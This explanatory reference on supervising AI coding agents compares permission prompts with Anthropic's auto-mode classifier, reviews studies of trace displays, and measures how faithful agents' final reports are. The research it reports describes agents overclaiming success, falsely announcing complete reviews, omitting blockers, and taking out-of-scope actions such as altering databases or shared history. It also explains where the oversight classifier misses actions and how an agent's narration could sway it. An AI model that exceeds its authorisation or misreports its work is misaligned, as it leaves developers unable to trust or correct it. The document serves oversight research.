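The gap between the testers and the check is harder to dismiss. Even if developers working on their own code caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 54%, well short of the check's 89%. However, the comparison counts only the dangerous commands caught, so a check that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

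The experiment also counted prompts, not words, so it is evidence about the burden of many small interruptions but not about long narration. Testing narration would mean keeping the number of prompts fixed and changing how much the agent writes between them.

Anthropic sells the product that did best in the comparison. The developer Simon Willison, writing in August 2026, agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approvals. But he pointed out that the check still let 11% through, and he wanted more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

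### Approvals and refusals in everyday use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the rate was 97%. Anthropic takes a rate that high as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers have stopped checking, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who catches every dangerous request refuses 0.1% of all requests as dangerous, and one who catches 13.6% of them refuses 0.014%. Their overall approval rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to detect in field data. OpenAI's Auto-review approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, but that doesn't mean it has stopped checking them.

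The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, agents may have made fewer bad requests, or the users who refused most often may have switched modes.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The difference probably reflects both what users are asked to approve and how much attention they give it. A plan can be unsatisfactory in many ways, and rejecting it is the normal way to ask for changes, whereas users rarely have a reason to refuse a command that runs the tests.

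Settings files are better evidence that people want the prompts to stop. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad, at another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. People can't catch a harmful command at a prompt they never see, so manual approval protects them less in practice than a test of prompt-reading would suggest.

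Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

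These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets a session flagged. For example, manual and auto mode could be equally safe, each with ten seriously harmful sessions out of 10,000. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

Users also chose their own mode, which could explain some or all of the gap. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so anyone who follows that advice will do their riskiest work under manual approval. The field data are consistent with auto mode being safer, but the experiment is much stronger evidence because the person and the check judged the same commands.

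### What the automated check misses

In auto mode, the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews only some actions. The agent can read and search files without review. Most edits inside the project folder also skip review, and the developer can inspect them later in the diff. Most other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A quick first stage passes whatever looks safe, and a slower second stage reasons about the rest. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

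An earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls when Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to go further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

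When dangerous actions are rare, even a low rate of false blocks can make most blocks false alarms. Suppose ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous. At those rates, the check would block about eight of the ten, plus 40 harmless actions, so five blocks in six would be false alarms. A person who had to rule on all 48 would soon get used to overriding them. Sending the refusal back to the agent instead avoids this and usually takes one retry.

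In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode 128 harder requests whose aim was clear but whose limits were not, such as a request to clean up old files that didn't say whose. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because the classifier doesn't review certain kinds of action, which made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. Anthropic's figure was 17%, and Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the different workload.

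Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same requests through newer versions of three products. Claude Code's check missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. They then added one sentence to each request stating its limits and reran the checks on the same actions. In one example, the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a named user and component.

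| Test of Claude Code's check | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases from Anthropic staff | 17% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Ambiguous requests, April 2026 | 81% |
| Ambiguous requests, November 2026 | 54% |
| The November actions with limits stated | 8% |

The misses fell to 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. Wrongful blocks also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help. The reason seems to be that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so no checker could have detected the violation.

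The developer who made the request may recognise a colleague's files even if they never mentioned them to the agent, and this is the best argument for keeping a person involved. But the developer can supply that knowledge once, in the request, instead of at every permission prompt. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The sentences stating the limits came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were complete. A developer writing from memory will leave things out, so the benefit will be smaller.

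### Removing the agent's narration

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results mainly because they can contain hostile instructions.

Anthropic also tried leaving both in, and the classifier did worse on cases where the agent had gone too far. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. The classifier had the fewest misses when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

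Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison, and because it added narration and results together, either could have caused the drop. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of adding results separately, using nine models. When the limits were unstated, adding results made little difference, with misses going from 58% to 62%. When the limits were stated, adding results cut misses from 9% to 2%. For example, an instruction to cancel job 4127 is impossible to judge without an earlier result that identifies the job's owner. Command results therefore seem worth including once the limits are clear, at least where nobody has tampered with the results. This makes narration a more likely cause of the drop in Anthropic's test, but doesn't prove it.

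Nobody has shown that narration harms a person's decisions in the same way. But people usually see the narration first, because the agent explains what it is about to do before asking permission. A sensible precaution is to read the command and compare it with the original request before reading the agent's reason for it.

### Which actions to allow, automate or keep for a person

The evidence favours having an automated check handle routine permission requests and leaving very few to people. The division below is a matter of judgement, and a team should adjust it to what its agents can access.

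| Action | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading project files, running the usual tests | Nobody, under a narrow rule | Little can go wrong, and prompts would be constant |
| Editing project files under version control | Nobody during the run | The diff shows the change, and the developer can undo it |
| Other shell commands, web requests, new packages | The automated check | There are too many for a person to read with care |
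| Deleting files or changing shared resources | The automated check, with limits stated in the request | Whether the action is acceptable depends on whose they are |
| Changing a live database, deploying, granting access | A person, with the check still on | A mistake is costly, and the requests are few enough to read |
| Anything the task never needs | Nobody, because a rule or missing access prevents it | There is no decision to make |

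Rules that let an agent act without a permission prompt should be narrow. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends allowing exact commands such as `cargo test`, which runs one project's tests, rather than every command that starts with `python`. Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest such rules.

If people would always refuse a request, a firm prohibition is better than a prompt, which they could approve by mistake. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% of practitioners said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said the same of full administrator rights. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the bad actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only 40% of the bad actions,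 compared with 60% for people who had no rules and decided on each action individually.

Telling the agent "don't deploy" in conversation helps, because the classifier treats it as a reason to block. But Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that this instruction can be lost when a long session is shortened to fit the model's memory, and recommends a deny rule for a guarantee. The settings that hold deny rules can also force a prompt for chosen commands, even in auto mode, so that a person still decides on the actions in the fifth row of the table.

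The few prompts that remain are worth checking carefully. If the command runs a script, the reviewer should read the script. If it deletes or changes data, the reviewer should first have the agent list the affected items. If it still isn't clear what the command will do, the reviewer should refuse it and ask for a simpler one.

Limiting what the agent can access is safer still, because it works even when both the person and the check wrongly approve a request. The developer in the discount-code example could give the agent a database account that can read tables but not alter them. The script would then fail even if it had been approved.

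## Finding an error in a long trace

After a run, the developer can read the trace at their own pace, and it often contains evidence of a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction. The other 28% of failed runs contained no such evidence, so a person reading the trace would have needed outside knowledge to spot the mistake.

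Most developers don't read whole traces, so they can miss clues to an error. Designers have therefore tried replacing the scrolling log with flowcharts, lists and linked evidence. In experiments, these displays usually make people faster, but they don't always help them catch more errors.

### Wrong results that people accepted

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its trace shows the plan, every action with a written explanation, screenshots, and summaries of groups of actions. All the participants worked at a large technology company. None of the tasks involved writing software, so the results may not fully apply to coding agents.

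In the first study, 12 people each supervised three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations. These figures reflect both how often the agent made mistakes and how often the person failed to correct them.

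The aquarium task shows how small the errors could be. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which changes the price. Only two people noticed that, one because the agent asked about it and one because they happened to be watching. In the single wrong pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three added items, although the browser showed only two.

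Nine of the 12 participants found the text, plans or screenshots verbose or repetitive. Many looked at the final result first and opened the trace only if something seemed off. This is a sensible way to catch absurd results, but it can miss errors such as an estimated ticket price, which looks like a real one.

### Flowcharts, citations and requirement lists

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays and tested them with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick against each requirement the agent had met. The full trace remained available throughout.

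Participants saw a finished task and had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. Each display came with three tasks, and the answer was wrong in two of them.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Citation summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
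| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

People did best with the list of requirements, but this is weak evidence that it is the best display. Each display had its own set of tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. People also spent over two minutes longer with the requirements list and consulted the original trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations). This extra checking could explain some of the difference.

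Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

A flowchart encourages this mistake because correct and incorrect runs can pass through the same boxes. The agent visits the official site, finds the prices and multiplies them by the number of visits. The error is either inside a box, such as a price the agent guessed, or a missing box that the agent should have added.

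A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a reasonable-looking process proves. Suppose that one answer in five is wrong, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs with a right answer and 85% of runs with a wrong one. Among the runs that look reasonable, 18% still have a wrong answer (0.17 / 0.93). Seeing a reasonable process therefore lowers the chance of a wrong answer only from 20% to 18%, although the reviewer may well feel that they have checked the work.

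Removing the process altogether caused different problems. Several participants struggled to connect the requirements to what the agent had done, and one complained that the "context is very torn apart". The researchers therefore kept the requirements list in their final design but linked each item to the trace.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

The third study compared that design with Magentic-UI's ordinary trace. The new display marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant passage of the trace and highlighted the evidence in the screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong, with about five minutes for each.

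| | Ordinary trace | Linked requirements list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row is a reconstruction from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. It gives a catch rate of 54% with either display, so the entire gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace.

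The researchers report the differences as effect sizes. People caught wrong answers 41.2 seconds faster with the new display, and their times had a standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds, so the effect size is 41.2 / 61.7 = 0.67, or 0.65 after a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, and the effect on confidence in missed errors was 0.85.

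With only 12 participants, all these numbers are very uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, where one unit is roughly 23 percentage points, so the new display could plausibly have lowered accuracy by 12 points or raised it by 22. The interval for the time to catch a wrong answer (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero, so the display may not have reduced that time at all. The interval for confidence in missed errors (0.01 to 1.88) barely excludes zero and is based on 11 missed errors with each display, some probably missed by the same person.

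The confidence result, if it is real, matters more than the time saved. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one (3.6 against 5.1). With the new display, that gap disappeared (4.8 against 4.7). Developers who recheck whatever feels doubtful would then be no more likely to recheck a wrong answer than a right one.

The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers placed them by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. But they could use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Few people would do that in everyday use, so it may have hidden a difference between the displays that would otherwise appear.

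A second experiment with a different tool had much the same outcome. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place. Fourteen people checked eight answers and corrected them where necessary, using this system for four and ordinary source links for the other four. Both versions included the step-by-step trace.

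Participants took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with the reopened pages, compared with 168 seconds with the source links. Accuracy was 82% compared with 75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants found the right one in 19 of 28 trials, compared with 17 of 28. But their confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Some participants confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted the answer without checking whether those actions were correct.

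Zhang and colleagues also went through 96 browsing traces by hand and found that only 25% of the steps were needed to check the answer. If the same were true of a 30,000-word coding trace, a reviewer would need to read about 7,500 words, which would take 32 minutes instead of 126. Their software found 86% of the relevant pages. So a good display can greatly improve the chance that a reviewer reads the right passage. The reviewer still has to notice what is wrong with it, and neither experiment gives much evidence that the displays helped with that.

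### VibeTrace and the structured view of a coding run

The clearest improvement in accuracy comes from a study of coding traces, *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026). It presents VibeTrace, a visual display for the open-source coding agent OpenCode. The researchers first interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who questioned the reliability of agent-written summaries, so VibeTrace bases its display on recorded actions and not on the agent's narration.

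The display divides each request into trace cards, one for each subtask or subagent. Each card has a small diagram running from the request to the outcome, with one node for each action. An icon distinguishes a file edit from a search or a shell command. Nodes are larger for actions that took longer and more opaque for actions that used more tokens, and failed actions are red. Below the diagram, the card lists the total time, tokens, cost and number of calls to the language model.

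Three features help the user move around a long run:

- A cost filter picks out the actions that took the most time or tokens, which can reveal where an agent got stuck.
- Linked views connect the diagram to the record behind it. Clicking on a node opens the matching part of the conversation and the log.
- Forking lets the user return to an earlier action, give a new instruction and continue from there. The original attempt stays on screen as a separate branch.

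One participant used forking on a web application that suggests meals. The agent had chosen a visual style without asking, so he went back to the point just before it started building and told it to settle the design first. This kept the earlier discussion of features. Forking makes an error easier to correct once someone has found it, but the researchers did not test whether it helps people find more errors.

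They tested the display itself with 20 people who had used coding agents. Each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions about ten excerpts from real coding sessions, five shown as OpenCode's ordinary terminal output and five in VibeTrace. Some questions were about what the agent had done, and others were about where an error was or what had caused it. Participants answered 76% of the questions correctly with the terminal output and 95% with VibeTrace, and the average time per question fell from 99.7 to 44.0 seconds. Both differences are far larger than chance would normally produce.

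*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports an even larger gain. Ten developers looked for the causes of failed coding runs. They identified 42% of the causes from the raw trace, 68% when they could also read a chatbot's explanation, and 89% from a structured report with a diagram. But the report stated the cause outright, so the 89% mostly measures whether developers could read the report. Each developer also saw only one failed run in each format.

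### Why accuracy rose in one study and not in the other

Participants in the VibeTrace study answered questions about a trace that contained the answers, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether a result was true. A better display can help someone find the step where a command failed, but it can't show a ticket price that the agent never looked up.

The questions also contained hints that a developer reviewing an ordinary run doesn't have. Being asked to locate an error implies that there is one, and the multiple-choice options narrow down where it could be. Joshi's participants had the first hint too, because they knew that every run had failed.

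The errors also looked different. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish failures that are visible in the agent's behaviour from those that only someone who knows the requirements can recognise. An agent that keeps repeating a failing command is visibly failing, and VibeTrace's red nodes are very good at showing this. They don't help when an agent does the wrong thing without apparent trouble.

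Even a visible failure can appear long after the mistake that caused it. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, using models from 2025 such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but half showed no outward sign of trouble until around step 16. The first red node is therefore a good place to start, but the reader will probably have to work backwards from it.

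An agent's errors are usually easier to notice in code than in web browsing. A broken command usually returns an error message, and a developer can run a test, but there is no warning when an agent misreads a web page. Some faults in code are just as hard to notice, such as the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. These resemble the aquarium prices more than a failed command, so VibeTrace's 95% is probably far too high for them.

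The two results may not conflict. The study of the requirements list had only 12 participants, and its interval reaches a gain of about 22 points, so it can't rule out a gain as large as VibeTrace's 19. But VibeTrace's gain doesn't show that reviewers would catch more wrong results, because nobody asked its participants to judge whether a result was wrong.

### One faulty run in three displays

The discount-code run from the start of this reference contains three faults. The agent changed the database although the developer had told it not to, it compared the expiry date with the server's clock, and the tests of discount codes never ran. Suppose the developer approved the script and the run finished. With the narration and file contents removed, the raw log might look like this:

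```
 1  search  "discount"                       9 matches
 2  read    checkout/coupons.py
 3  read    checkout/basket.py
 4  read    models/discount.py
 5  read    tests/test_discounts.py
 6  write   scripts/prepare_codes.py         14 lines
 7  edit    checkout/coupons.py              +6 -1
 8  edit    checkout/basket.py               +2 -0
 9  run     python scripts/prepare_codes.py  ok
10  run     pytest                           212 passed, 3 skipped
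```

A process summary of the same run would be a single sentence, accurate in every part: the agent located the discount code, prepared the data, added an expiry check and ran the test suite.

A linked requirements list would start from the request. The table shows where a reviewer could see each fault.

| Fault | Raw log | Process summary | Linked requirements list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script changes the database | In one line of the script written at step 6 | Hidden behind "prepared the data" | Red cross beside "leave the database alone", linked to that line |
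| The discount tests did not run | "3 skipped" at step 10, with the test names further down in the output | Hidden behind "ran the test suite" | Question mark beside "expired codes fail at checkout", linked to the test names |
| The check uses the server's clock | In one comparison in the edit at step 7 | Not visible | Listed as an assumption about what "expired" means, linked to the edit |

The full raw log contains all three faults, but each is one line among thousands of words. The summary is quick to read but contains none of them. In VibeTrace, no node would be red, because every command succeeded. The cost filter might even make the reader less likely to check the database change, since a script that adds a column finishes in a moment and uses few tokens. The reader would have to notice the shell command at step 9 and open the script to see what it does.

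This version of the requirements list has no errors, which makes it look like clearly the best option. In practice, another model would probably have to write the list, and that model might rely on the agent's narration. If the agent had written that it prepared the codes "without affecting existing data", the list could easily have a green tick beside the database requirement. That would be worse than the raw log, because the tick would give the developer a reason not to check.

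The link gives the developer a way to catch such a mistake, which a tick alone would not. If they click on the tick, the 14-line script opens and they can see the line that adds a column. The link should lead to an action or a command's output, not to the agent's description of its own work.

Assumptions are harder to list than requirements, because someone has to realise that the agent made a choice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants valued the assumptions, and some became suspicious when a display listed few or none. They were right to be suspicious, because an empty list can mean that the agent had nothing to decide or that the software failed to detect its decisions.

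### Whether length alone makes errors harder to find

No published experiment appears to have varied the length of an agent's trace while keeping its actions, errors and layout the same. Every comparison in this section changed the layout and content along with the length. The idea that a shorter trace leads to a higher catch rate is therefore a reasonable inference from the reading budget and the research on attention.

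The closest experiment used explanations of single answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 people answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers varied how certain the model sounded and how much it wrote. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave the answer without a reason.

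Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with none. The longer explanations also contained more reasons, so length alone may not explain the effect, and 115 words is far shorter than a trace that takes two hours to read. Still, the result suggests that extra text can make a wrong answer more convincing, a harm the reading budget doesn't include.

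The evidence on full reasoning traces is less clear. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people difficult science and mathematics problems, each with an AI's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. One group of 25 people saw the model's full reasoning, another saw a summary of it, and a third saw only the answer. The paper concludes that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not the answers are correct.

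The study's figures support only half of that claim. People accepted 76% of the right answers with the full trace, 65% with the summary and 61% with no explanation. For wrong answers, the shares work out to about 55%, 52% and 53%, in the same order. In this experiment, the long trace helped people recognise right answers but made no visible difference to wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger effect on wrong answers, with an added explanation increasing people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

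The popularity of a format is a poor guide to whether it helps people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people look for seeded errors in short pieces of reasoning laid out in six formats. The overall favourite was a format that states a plan and then carries it out. People located 57% of the errors in it and raised a false alarm on 19% of the correct examples. With plain step-by-step text, they located 95.5% and raised false alarms on 8%. The formats differed in wording and length as well as structure, and the examples averaged only about four steps, so the result doesn't mean that plain text is best for a long trace.

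### Searching a trace with the request in hand

No study has tested a complete method for searching a coding trace, but the evidence suggests starting with the request. The reviewer can write down what must be true if the agent has done the job, including anything it was told to leave alone. It is best to do this before the run, because someone who has just read the agent's account may find it hard to think of a requirement the agent missed.

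For each requirement, the reviewer then looks for an action or a result that proves it was met. The reviewer can use a tick or a sentence in a summary to find the evidence, but should open the evidence itself at least for requirements where an error would have serious consequences. If the trace contains no evidence either way, the requirement is unconfirmed, even if the process looks reasonable.

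Reviewers can next look for what the agent decided by itself, starting with any word in the request that has two meanings and any value the agent needed but couldn't find. They can then go through the actions by type. Deletions, database commands, new packages and scripts that the agent wrote and then ran are usually few enough to open one by one. Filtering by cost helps explain why a run was slow, but it can miss the most damaging command, which may cost very little.

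If the run has an obvious failure, the reviewer can start there and read backwards until the agent's actions make sense again. That is also the right point to fork or restart from, because forking just before the error message would often keep the mistake that caused it.

Some questions are quicker to answer by testing the software than by reading the trace. To check that expired codes fail at the right moment, a developer could set a test customer's time zone a few hours behind the server's, enter a code that expires at midnight, and see whether checkout still accepts it that evening. Looking for the same evidence in the trace could take half an hour.

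## Checking the agent's final report

Developers who skip the trace usually decide from the final report whether the work is done. A pull request description is often a version of the same report, written for colleagues. A short report takes less than a minute to read, so the main difficulty is working out what the agent left out and which of its claims are false.

### One action in eleven

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares what coding agents planned, did and reported. It uses a release of Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat collection with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. About 83% of the sessions came from Claude Code.

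Each session can leave three records. The plan is anything the agent wrote about what it intended to do, in prose or in a task list. The log is the software's automatic record of tool calls. The report is the agent's last message. A language model split the plans into steps and the reports into claims. The researchers then sorted the steps, claims and tool calls into the same six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They matched each claim to at most one tool call, using file or command names where possible and otherwise using a model to choose the match.

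The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. A model given only the report scored 0.20 out of 1 at reconstructing the log.

These figures overstate the problem because they mostly reflect how short the reports are. Each claim can match only one action, even if a claim like "I updated the checkout code" describes a dozen edits, so a report with four claims about 59 actions can cover at most 7% of them. The median report covered 5%. Covering all 59 actions would take 59 entries, which nobody would want in a report.

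A report that leaves out many of the agent's actions is hardly a sign that the developer will later change or remove its code. In sessions where the developer did so, reports left out about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

### What happens to dropped plans

The researchers could compare a plan with a log in 2,646 sessions. Agents dropped an average of 27.7% of the steps they had planned, which is one or two steps in a typical plan of six. To measure how far a run departed from its plan, the researchers also took the order of the steps into account:

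divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order / all planned steps)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it, run the tests and look something up online. It then runs the tests before editing and never goes online. At most two of the four planned steps appear in the planned order, so the divergence is 0.5. The average divergence was 0.36.

Dropping a step is often reasonable, because an agent that has read the code may find the step unnecessary. Diverging from the plan was not related to whether developers later changed the agent's code. A dropped step matters more when it was a test or something the developer had asked for.

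Only about 5% of the agents' claims, or roughly one for every five reports, described something they hadn't done. Some of those would have been reassurances such as "I did not modify the config".

When a run departed from its plan, the report tended to resemble the plan. The researchers scored each report by how much of its sequence of actions fitted the plan, minus how much fitted the log. The median score was zero, so the typical report was no closer to one than to the other. But scores rose as runs moved further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55), and in the sessions that departed furthest, the typical report was closer to the plan than to the log.

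Part of this correlation comes from how the score is calculated. If every planned step appears in the log in order, anything in the report that fits the plan also fits the log, so the score can't be above zero. Positive scores become possible only as planned steps go missing from the log. The sorting may also contribute. The researchers sorted plans and reports by their wording but tool calls by tool name and command, so the same action could match between the plan and the report but not the log. The tendency is probably weaker than 0.55 suggests, although the calculation alone wouldn't make the typical report closer to the plan than to the log.

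A final report that matches the plan is weak evidence that the agent carried the plan out. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, some of whom treated the plan as proof that the agent had done the work. A matching report could easily strengthen that belief.

### How often the claims are false

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used a model to judge whether the agents' claims were supported. It found no support for 35.3% of them. But when the researchers checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56%. The model accepted 67% of those claims and the human coder accepted 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the 35.3% figure. In one example of an unsupported claim, an agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any of them. In another, an agent announced a pull request, although its log contained no command that would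 create one.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give a more reliable count in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. One researcher compared 435 reports from SWE-chat, each from a different session, with the records of the agent's work, and a second verified the results. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what the records established. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37%).

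The share of individual claims that are unfaithful must be lower than the share of reports that contain one. If every report had four claims, each equally likely to be unfaithful and independent of the others, finding at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of reports would mean that about 11% of claims were unfaithful (1 − 0.89⁴ = 0.37). A reader who spot-checks one claim in such a report will usually find that it is faithful.

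Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, sometimes after making real edits and passing real checks. In one case, a user's database was missing tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then discovered that its new code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

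Dealing with such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of agent time. The minutes exclude the time users spent reading, testing and typing, so the total time was longer.

### Claims to have read everything

A claim to have reviewed every file deserves particular suspicion. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service and a release check for a payments service. All the files fitted within each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to that file, a very lenient standard. They also asked the agents how they had scoped their reviews.

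| What happened | Runs | Share of all 1,140 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| It skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 19% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80% came with a misleading report. In 409 cases, the agent falsely announced a complete review. Even if all 366 agents that opened every file had also announced one, more than half of the 775 announcements would have been false.

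Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The extra misses come from skipping files, not from the false claim, but the claim removes the reader's reason to look at the skipped files.

Reports from different models also mislead in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 skipped files, its reports never left the gap unmentioned, but they falsely claimed completeness 59% of the time. Grok-4.6's reports made that claim in 10% of its incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in 66%. A developer who has learned to distrust one agent's claims of completeness could still miss gaps that another agent leaves out of its report.

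### Obstacles that go unmentioned

OpenAI found similar omissions in two of its newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to the system card highlights that Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section titled "Blocker Deception". The two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so a newer model can do well overall and still write less candid reports.

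Developers can ask the agent to list everything it couldn't find, run or finish. But an empty list doesn't guarantee that there were no obstacles.

### Pull request descriptions

The reader of a pull request can compare the agent's description directly with the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, did this for 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a serious mismatch in 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

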